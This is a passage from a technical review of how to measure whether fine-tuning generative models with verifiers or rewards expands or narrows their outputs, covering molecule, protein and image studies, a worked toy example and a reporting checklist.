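The solution is proportional to $q^{\,\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$ on accepted outputs and zero elsewhere. If an accepted output's density under the base model is a millionth of the peak density, it becomes four millionths of the new peak with $\alpha = 9$ and a quarter of the new peak with $\alpha = 1/9$. A small $\alpha$ therefore allows much more expansion but relies much more on the verifier. Combining a weak verifier with others and accepting only outputs that pass them all gives a stricter test.

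Each round has two steps:

1. **Expand.** Fine-tune towards improbable outputs, using the scores at all noise levels. The noise levels near the finished sample get little weight, because the score becomes unstable there.
2. **Project.** Fine-tune away from outputs that the verifier rejects. Done exactly, this gives the same distribution as discarding the rejected samples.

If every round is exact, the objective after $K$ rounds is within $\lambda D/K$ of its optimum, where $\lambda$ is the total weight of the noise levels and $D$ is the KL divergence of the optimal process from the base model's. This bound is very loose after a few rounds. With $\lambda = 1$ and $D = 100$ nats, for example, the gap after five rounds could still be as large as 20 nats. A second theorem allows for errors but requires shrinking step sizes. The experiment on drug-like molecules used a constant step size and three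 rounds.

De Santi and colleagues tested the method on small organic molecules (the QM9 dataset) and drug-like ones (GEOM-Drugs). They represented each molecule as a sorted list of the distances between all pairs of its atoms and computed a Vendi score from these lists. The weak verifier rejected molecules with two atoms too close together. A molecule counted as valid if it passed the verifier and the standard checks of RDKit, a chemistry program.

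The minimum distance is 0.975 ångströms in the main text and 0.9 in the appendix. An ordinary bond between oxygen and hydrogen is about 0.96 ångströms long, so at 0.975 the filter would reject real alcohols and would not be a weak verifier in the sense defined earlier.

On QM9, Flow Expander raised the Vendi score from 89 to 100, and 81% of its samples were valid. FDC, an earlier exploration method without a verifier, reached 103, with 69% of samples valid. On the drug-like molecules, Flow Expander raised the Vendi score from 476 to 529 and validity from 72% to 82%, while FDC reached a score of 508 with 66% validity.

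The drug result is less certain than these averages suggest. Across eight runs, the 95% intervals are 466 to 629 for the Vendi score and 70% to 90% for validity, and both contain the base model's value. Other settings show how the two measures trade off:

| Flow Expander setting | Valid | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 89% | 481 |
| Reported in the main text | 82% | 529 |
| More exploratory | 68% | 797 |
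| Most exploratory | 37% | 2,068 |

The cautious setting clearly improved validity but hardly changed diversity. The very high diversity at the least cautious setting is probably a sign of damage, because a molecule whose atoms have drifted apart has very unusual distances between them and so looks highly novel. Both columns come from the same batches of 5,000 samples, so invalid molecules seem to count towards the Vendi score. Computing the score on an equal number of valid samples from each model would be better.

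In the projection step, the researchers also replaced the filter's yes-or-no check with a smooth score averaged over all pairs of atoms, because the fine-tuning algorithm needs a gradient. In a ten-atom molecule, moving one pair from 1.0 to 0.5 ångströms apart lowers this score by only 0.003. Stretching every distance from 2.5 to 2.6 ångströms raises it by 0.014, so making a molecule slightly larger more than offsets the penalty for a collision.

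### Why a model's own samples may miss the frontier

A simpler way to expand a model's range is to sample from the model, keep the samples the verifier accepts, train on them and repeat. This only works if some samples already lie near the edge of that range, in a direction where more valid designs exist. Lee and colleagues calculate how rare such samples can be.

In their example, the base model is a normal distribution that is wide in a few directions and narrow in $m$ others. A useful sample has to meet two conditions. It must lie unusually far out in the narrow directions, at a distance that at most a share $\eta$ of samples exceed. It must also point within an angle $\varphi$ of the one direction that leads to new valid designs. Distance and direction are independent here, so the probabilities multiply:

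$$\Pr(\text{useful sample}) \leq \eta \, \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{m-1}{2}\cos^2\varphi\right)$$

If $\eta = 0.01$ and $\varphi = 45°$, the bound is about one in 1,200 with 11 narrow directions and about one in seven trillion with 101. With 101 directions, a billion samples have at most a 0.014% chance of including a useful one. The verifier can't help, because it only checks what the model produces.

Lee and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a general impossibility result. The illustration depends on valid directions being rare. If half of all directions led to valid designs, the second condition would only halve the probability.

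The example also shows a problem with the generable set. All these frontier points count as generable because their density is above its threshold, yet no realistic number of samples would include one. In high dimensions, a region can have fairly high density and still contain almost none of the probability.

### Active Flow Expansion

The method from June 2026 searches for the frontier deliberately. It treats the verifier as a black box, so it needs no gradient from it:

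1. Draw a batch of outputs, typically 64, and have the verifier mark them.
2. Learn to predict the marks from the generator's own hidden features at an intermediate noise level, and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. In the molecule and protein experiments, the uncertainty is the disagreement among five small networks.
3. Draw the next batch from the current model, with extra weight on uncertain outputs.
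4. Have the verifier mark the new batch, add it to the stored samples, and train the generator on the accepted ones. Then return to step 2.

Step 3 multiplies the density of each output by $e^{\sigma/\alpha}$, up to a constant, where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an output whose uncertainty is 0.5 higher than another's gets a multiplier about 148 times as large. This is far too small to overcome odds of trillions to one in a single round, so the method has to move the frontier outward gradually over many rounds.

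The guarantee has the same step-by-step form. Suppose a design counts as valid if the verifier accepts it with a probability of at least 0.5, and a known design has a probability of 0.9. If this probability can fall by at most 0.2 per unit of distance in the feature space, and we allow 0.1 for error, then every design within 1.5 units is one step away. By the theorem, after enough verified samples, the generable set very probably contains everything within a chosen number of such steps. The theorem doesn't cover valid designs separated from the known ones by a gap too wide for one step.

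The theorem assumes that acceptance varies smoothly over a fixed set of features, although the real features change during training. It also assumes that the sampler nearly finds the most uncertain output that the model can generate. The strongest assumption is that each update gives high density to the regions that the evidence indicates are valid. This assumes that the training works, which is much of what we want to find out.

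#### A checkerboard test

In two dimensions, one can check coverage directly. Lee and colleagues used a three-by-three checkerboard with five valid squares that touch only at their corners. The base model's samples cluster tightly around the left edge of the middle square, and about a quarter of them fall in the invalid square next to it. Active Flow Expansion raised coverage of the valid area from 1.2% to 94.3%, and validity from 76% to 96%. Training only on accepted samples left coverage at 1.1%.

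The stated procedure can't have produced the 94.3%, however. It sorts 3,000 samples into 10,000 bins, of which about 5,560 are valid, so coverage would be only 54% even if every sample landed in a different valid bin. The published figure must come from more samples or from a smoothed estimate. A model that sampled uniformly from the valid bins would need about 16,000 samples to reach 94%. Coverage figures are therefore hard to interpret without the sample size and bin size.

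#### Molecules, peptides and proteins

In higher dimensions, the study counts clusters of valid samples. It goes through the samples one by one and starts a new cluster whenever a sample is far enough from all existing cluster centres.

| Task | Measure | Base model | Training on accepted samples | Active Flow Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules | Clusters | 36 | 89 | 144 |
| Peptides | Clusters | 44 | 60 | 358 |
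| Peptides | Valid | 39% | 71% | 42% |
| Proteins | Clusters | 67 | 50 | 103 |
| Proteins | Valid | 71% | 88% | 84% |

Active Flow Expansion found the most clusters in every task. For drug-like molecules, its validity was about the same as with training on accepted samples (57% compared with 59%). But training on accepted samples also more than doubled the number of clusters for these molecules, so a model can sometimes reach new valid designs by training on its own samples. Self-training without the verifier reduced validity to zero for peptides.

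Counting clusters among valid samples is better than scoring the diversity of all samples, because novel but invalid samples don't raise the count. The count can still be misleading in several ways.

The molecule counts use 500 valid samples from each model, however many draws it took to get them. On QM9, only 12% of samples were valid after self-training without a verifier, yet the cluster count was 43, almost the same as the 45 for training on accepted samples. Getting 500 valid molecules would take about 4,100 draws from the first model and 525 from the second.

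For proteins, the count accumulates over all 512 rounds of training, so it can include designs that the method found early but the final model no longer produces.

It is also unclear how broad the clusters are. The paper describes 0.85 as a cutoff on similarity, which would make the molecules in a cluster nearly identical. But the reported Vendi score is 255, and 500 molecules in 36 such clusters couldn't score much above 130. The cutoff was probably a distance of 0.85, which would make the clusters much broader.

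Most importantly, the totals can't show shrinkage, because the 144 clusters of drug-like molecules might include all 36 of the base model's or none. To find out, one can pool equal numbers of valid samples from both models, cluster them together, and count the clusters that contain samples from only the base model, only the fine-tuned model, or both. A second set of base samples serves as the control, as in the other tests.

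### Verifiers that are too weak or too strict

In these experiments, an output counts as "valid" if it passes a fairly weak check. For molecules, a program first relaxes the geometry, which may repair badly placed atoms, and the verifier of Lee and colleagues then checks for plausible bonds and a single connected structure. For proteins, the verifier requires a sufficiently high confidence score for the fold from ESMFold, a structure predictor. The protein generator was trained on variants of a fluorescent protein, but a new variant can pass this check without being fluorescent.

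The same verifier both guides the training and scores the result. If the model learns to exploit a flaw in the verifier, the flawed outputs count as expansion. A second verifier not used in training would help catch this, as would people who judge samples without knowing where they came from.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran such a human check in *Verifier-Guided Synthetic Augmentation for 3D Human Shape Generation*. They had 4,498 body scans from only ten people. They generated new body shapes with a simple statistical model, screened them with a verifier, and trained a diffusion model on the real scans plus 12,000 accepted shapes. In a blinded study, participants preferred shapes the verifier had accepted over shapes it had rejected.

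The study reports the share of all samples that pass (86%) separately from the coverage of the accepted ones. Its control is a diffusion model trained on 12,000 accepted samples from an earlier diffusion model. The control scored 0.568 on a measure that combines acceptance and coverage, compared with 0.752 for the main method. It did no better than a model trained on the real scans alone, which fits the argument that a model's own samples may add little.

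This verifier is too strict rather than too weak. It accepts a body only if each of 12 measurements, such as the ratio of left to right arm length, is within three standard deviations of the average in the training scans, so it would reject a real person with one arm much shorter than the other. A verifier calibrated on existing data can therefore reject the valid but unusual outputs that an expansion test is meant to detect.

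### Diversity collapse in image models

Fine-tuning an image generator for reward tends to narrow its output. In theory, this narrowing can be much more severe than with a verifier. A verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, so the ideal update keeps their relative probabilities. Image rewards usually come from a model that predicts people's preferences and gives almost every image a different score. The ideal update multiplies each image's probability by $e^{r/\alpha}$, up to a constant, where $r$ is the reward. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the probability of an image that scores 0.81 grows by a factor of 22,000 relative to one that scores 0.80. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the image with the highest reward.

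In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the collapse and proposed a remedy called DRIFT. They generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts. Their measures included the average squared distance between images for the same prompt in DreamSim, an embedding tuned to human judgements of similarity, and nearest-neighbour recall with the base model's images as the reference. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the preference model PickScore as the reward.

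| Model | DreamSim diversity | Recall | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.748 | 1.000 | 79.0 | 0.265 |
| GRPO | 0.380 | 0.199 | 36.9 | 0.593 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.295 | 43.7 | 0.550 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 0.297 | 44.9 | 0.919 |

Fine-tuning with GRPO halved the diversity of the images. The drop in recall is harder to interpret, because the base model's perfect score evidently comes from comparing its images with themselves. Even CADS, a sampling method that makes images more varied without changing the model's weights, has a recall of only 0.661. Scoring a fresh set of base-model images against the original set would show how much of the drop is due to fine-tuning.

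The KL penalty restored about 10% of the lost DreamSim diversity in this setting, and between 3% and 10% across the four combinations of two image models and two rewards. Its effect on reward is uncertain. The reward fell from 0.593 to 0.550 here but rose slightly in the other three combinations. With larger sets of prompts, it fell in two of the four. The experiments used only one penalty weight, 0.001, so they don't show how much diversity a stronger penalty would preserve or how much it would lower the reward.

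DRIFT makes three changes to GRPO. It trains on groups of images that resemble one another, which tends to exclude images with extreme rewards. It adds noise to the prompt's representation during training, and it gives a bonus to images that differ from the rest of their group.

Liu and colleagues present a proof that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof fails for a process that ends with a finished image, because the bonus for that image remains in the total reward. With a bonus weight of 0.5, an image with a reward of 0.88 and a diversity of 0.2 has a higher total reward than one with a reward of 0.90 and a diversity of 0.1. The bonus can counteract the collapse only because it changes the optimum.

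The bonus is based on DreamSim distances, so DRIFT trains directly on one of the measures in the table. Its advantage over GRPO with a KL penalty is large on that measure and small on the Vendi score, and the two methods' recall is practically the same. DRIFT's images therefore differ more from one another but don't cover more of what the base model produces. The two methods' recall is also within 0.03 in two of the other three combinations. In the third, Stable Diffusion 3.5 with PickScore, DRIFT's recall is about twice as high (0.17 compared with 0.08).

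## Running the whole comparison on a small example

The diversity measures disagreed about DRIFT. The reasons for such disagreements are easier to see in an example small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a model can produce only six outputs. This example and its numbers are invented. The outputs are named after trees to avoid confusion with the counts $P$, $E$, $S$ and $O$ (preservation, expansion, shrinkage and neither).

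| Output | Latent position | Valid | Base probability | Fine-tuned probability | Score under base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | (0, 0) | yes | 0.400 | 0.620 | 0.92 |
| Birch | (4, 0) | yes | 0.250 | 0.200 | 1.39 |
| Cedar | (0, 4) | no | 0.200 | 0.050 | 1.61 |
| Dogwood | (4, 4) | yes | 0.145 | 0.004 | 1.93 |
| Elm | (2, 2) | yes | 0.004 | 0.120 | 5.52 |
| Fir | (6, 2) | no | 0.001 | 0.006 | 6.91 |

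Fine-tuning made Elm 30 times more common and Dogwood about 36 times rarer. A good comparison should detect both changes and also show that Fir, which became six times more common, is invalid.

### Scores and counts at a threshold of 0.01

A probability threshold of 0.01 corresponds to a cross-entropy threshold of 4.6 nats. At this threshold, the base model's effective support is Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. Fine-tuning removes Dogwood and adds Elm, so the fine-tuned model's effective support is Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm.

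The base model's effective support excludes 12.6% of the fine-tuned model's samples, compared with 0.5% of the base model's own. The fine-tuned model's effective support excludes 14.6% of the base model's samples, compared with 1.0% of the fine-tuned model's own.

The average score shows almost none of this. The fine-tuned samples average 1.64 nats under the base model, and the base model's own samples average 1.34. The fine-tuned average is about the same as the score of Cedar, a common base output. Elm adds 0.66 nats to the average, but fine-tuning also moved probability to Ash, which has the lowest score. If Elm's 12% had gone to Ash as well, the average would have been 1.08 nats, lower than the base model's.

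Among the four valid outputs, two are preserved (Ash and Birch), one is gained and one is lost. Retention is therefore 2/3, discovery is 1/3 and net change is 0.

These counts treat each output as a separate unit. If all six outputs are answers to a single question, the base model passes the verifier 79.9% of the time and the fine-tuned model 94.4%. The question therefore counts as preserved, even though one valid answer has almost disappeared.

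With real models too, the result can depend on whether we count questions or solution patterns. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) measures how much of a model's range of correct solution patterns survives RLVR. After GRPO training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model retained 94.2% of this range, but the share of MATH500 problems it solved within 64 attempts barely changed, going from 92.8% to 93.0%.

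### Why the hull test finds Fir and misses Elm

The four outputs in the base model's effective support are the corners of a square. If the corners of a hull in two dimensions are $(x_i, y_i)$ in order around the edge, its area is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\sum_i (x_i y_{i+1} - x_{i+1} y_i)\right|$$

which gives 16 here. Elm is halfway between Ash and Dogwood, so it is inside the square. Fir is outside, because its first coordinate is 6 and no corner exceeds 4. The hull test therefore flags 0.6% of the fine-tuned samples, all of them invalid, and misses the 12% that are both new and valid.

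The score depends on how often the base model produces an output, while hull membership depends on whether the output is a mixture of others in the latent space. Elm is rare but lies between common outputs. Averaging the two results or choosing the more impressive one would be a mistake.

Measuring distance gives a third result, because Elm and Fir are each 2.83 units from the nearest output in the base model's effective support, even though one is inside the hull and the other is outside. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) found that test samples a network classified correctly were closer to the training data than those it got wrong, both inside and outside the hull.

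Elm and Fir both count as new if we draw balls of radius 2 around the four common base outputs, but neither does if the radius is 3. Setting each ball's radius to the distance to the nearest neighbour doesn't solve the problem. If we list each of the four outputs once, every ball has a radius of 4 and the balls cover Elm and Fir. If we keep repeated samples, the nearest neighbour of a common output is usually an identical copy, so the radius is zero.

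The fine-tuned model's effective support has a triangular hull with an area of 8, because Elm lies on the line from Birch to Cedar. Hull coverage is 50%, which correctly reflects the loss of Dogwood. But gaining Elm adds no area, so comparing the hulls shows only shrinkage. Both hulls also include Cedar, which is invalid. Without it, the area is 8 for the base model and 4 for the fine-tuned model, and coverage is still 50%.

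A poorer encoder could hide even the loss. If it recorded only the first coordinate, Dogwood would have the same position as Birch, and coverage would be 100%. If it recorded only the second, Fir would fall between the other outputs, and the test would flag nothing.

### What happens with samples

The hulls so far exclude rare outputs based on their exact probabilities. With samples alone, the result depends on which rare outputs appear. Fir has a 0.63 chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 base samples. If it does, the base hull grows from 16 to 20 and the test no longer flags Fir.

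The fine-tuned hull grows as well. A set of 1,000 fine-tuned samples includes both Dogwood and Fir about 98% of the time, which gives a hull of 20 and a coverage of 100%. An analyst who trimmed only the fine-tuned samples would compare 8 with 20 and report 40%. The same two models can therefore have a coverage of 40%, 50% or 100%, depending on how the analyst treats rare samples.

Counting valid outputs has a similar problem. With 100 samples from each model, Elm has a 33% chance of appearing in the base samples, and Dogwood has the same chance of appearing in the fine-tuned ones. The table then shows both the gain of Elm and the loss of Dogwood 45% of the time, only one of them 44% of the time, and neither 11% of the time. With 1,000 samples from each model, it shows all four valid outputs as preserved 96% of the time.

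The frequencies are much more stable than these labels. In 100 samples from each model, Elm appears about 12 times for the fine-tuned model and usually not at all for the base model. Even if it appears once in the base samples, the difference is still clear. Recording only whether each output appeared would discard this evidence.

Removing duplicates also discards it. *SHELDON* (2026) compares how widely several AI systems search for solutions, and removes identical solutions before building their hulls. This makes sense for a search, because evaluating the same program twice explores nothing new. One system's 94 evaluations on a task covered only 18 distinct programs. But a model's repeats show how probable its outputs are. If we listed each output once, Fir would be one of six fine-tuned outputs instead of 0.6% of the samples.

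The sampling method can also determine the result before any outputs are sampled. Suppose each output is a single token and both models use top-p sampling at 0.95. This excludes Elm and Fir from the base model's outputs, and Dogwood and Fir from the fine-tuned model's. Elm then counts as gained and Dogwood as lost, even with a million samples.

### Moving the threshold to 0.003

Elm has a probability of 0.004 under the base model, and Dogwood has the same probability under the fine-tuned model. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.003 therefore puts both outputs in both effective supports. It also adds Fir, but only to the fine-tuned model's effective support. In the table, the figure in brackets is the share of a model's samples that fall outside its own effective support.

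| Measure | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned samples outside base support | 12.6% (0.5%) | 0.6% (0.1%) |
| Base samples outside fine-tuned support | 14.6% (1.0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Valid outputs: $P$, $E$, $S$, $O$ | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Retention, discovery, net change | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Area of base hull | 16 | 16 |
| Area of fine-tuned hull | 8 | 20 |
| Hull coverage | 50% | 100% |
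| Fine-tuned samples outside base hull | 0.6% | 0.6% |

At the lower threshold, the only expansion is Fir, an invalid output. If the verifier wrongly accepted it, Fir would count as a discovery, and the discovery rate and net change would both be 1/5. The opposite error matters more at 0.01. If the verifier rejected Elm because of its format, there would be no gain and net change would fall to −1/3.

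Net change is zero at both thresholds, once because a gain and a loss cancel out and once because there are none.

Under the relative threshold that Dufour and colleagues use, set here at 1% of the most probable output's probability, the cutoff is 0.004 for the base model and 0.0062 for the fine-tuned model. Elm is exactly on the base model's cutoff and counts as inside, so both models include it. Dogwood falls below the fine-tuned model's cutoff. The result differs from the earlier results, with one loss and no gain, partly because Ash became more probable and raised the cutoff.

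None of these choices affects the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Elm is 30 times more probable after fine-tuning, and Dogwood is 36 times less probable. The coverage profile at a ratio of 10 or more is 12% for the fine-tuned samples and 14.5% for the base samples. These two percentages are the best short description of the change when both models' probabilities are available.

### The order of work

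1. Choose the unit (texts, kinds of solution or questions) and the prompts. Fix the sampling settings, token limit, verifier and encoder, and choose at least two thresholds or sampling budgets before looking at any results.
2. Draw two independent sets of samples from the base model and two from the fine-tuned model, all the same size. Keep the repeats.
3. Compare the two base sets with each other on every measure, then do the same for the two fine-tuned sets. If identical models appear to differ by more than the expected amount, find the fault before continuing.
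4. Run the verifier on every sample. Record the number of passes for each unit and fill in the four counts.
5. Score every sample under both models. Report the shares beyond each threshold and the coverage profile in both directions.
6. Encode all the samples with the same frozen encoder and fit one projection on the pooled set. This keeps directions in which only the fine-tuned model varies, and it treats all the samples alike. Then run the hull test and a distance test.
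7. Put the results side by side for each output. Read the ones on which the measures disagree, as with Elm and Fir here, without knowing which model produced them.
8. Draw fresh samples for the apparent gains and losses, and repeat the comparison at the other thresholds or budgets and with less truncation in the sampler.

If a second base set is impractical, the first one can provide a rough control. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next sample will be new from the share of samples that appear exactly once. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025) prove in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* that the typical (root-mean-square) error of this estimate is at most $\sqrt{5/(n-2)}$ for $n$ samples, or about 7 percentage points for 1,000. The corresponding bound for the vertex estimate of the share of fresh samples outside a hull in $d$ dimensions is $\sqrt{(6d+7)/n}$,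 or about 14 points for 1,000 samples in two dimensions.

These bounds hold for any distribution, so they are conservative. In the simulations by Chatterjee and colleagues, the hull estimate's errors were well below the bound. Still, a bound of 14 points is too wide to confirm a control share of 1%, so a second set is better. The Good–Turing estimate is also useless for long texts, because almost every sample is unique, which puts the estimate close to 100%.

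### When probabilities, a verifier or an encoder is missing

Without probabilities from either model, you can use verified counts at several budgets and compare how often each output or kind of output appears. In the example, 100 samples are enough to reveal the changes in Elm and Dogwood. For continuous designs that never repeat exactly, you can count the clusters of valid samples that each model reaches, as Lee and colleagues do. If only one model's probabilities are available, you can score both sets of samples under that model. The base model's probabilities are enough to flag Elm, and the fine-tuned model's are enough to flag Dogwood.

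Without a verifier, an evaluator can use the probability ratios and read a blinded sample of the outputs that changed most. The evaluator could find Elm, Dogwood and Fir from the ratios, but couldn't tell from them that Fir is worthless or that producing less Cedar is an improvement. The comparison then measures a change in what the model writes, and a person has to judge whether that change is a gain in ability.

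Without a suitable encoder, the comparison has to omit the hull test. The scores and verified counts are still enough to detect both important changes in the example, but not to determine whether Elm is a new kind of output or a slight variation on Ash, so someone has to compare the two directly.

When only an encoder is available, it is better to use distances as well as the hull, because with the hull test alone, the only output counted as novel in this example would have been an invalid one. The result is better described as a change in the range of outputs.

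### What to report

- **Unit:** what counts as one item, and how many items each benchmark contains.
- **Threshold:** its value, whether it is absolute, relative or calibrated on samples, and the results at a second value.
- **Budget:** the number of samples per question or per model, and whether repeats count.
- **Decoding:** temperature, top-p, token limit and the share of answers cut off for each model.
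- **Verifier:** what it checks, how answers are converted before checking, and how many errors people found among accepted and rejected samples.
- **Encoder:** its name and input limit, how the projection was fitted, the number of dimensions, and the share of the variance they keep.
- **Controls:** the result of comparing the base model with itself on each measure, at the same sample size.
- **Counts:** $P$, $E$, $S$ and $O$ for each benchmark, with any rates calculated from them.
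- **Uncertainty:** intervals that account for both the choice of questions and the sampling of answers, and the number of separate training runs. In the example, 2,000 samples would put the 12.6% between about 11% and 14%, but would say nothing about whether a second training run would also lose Dogwood.
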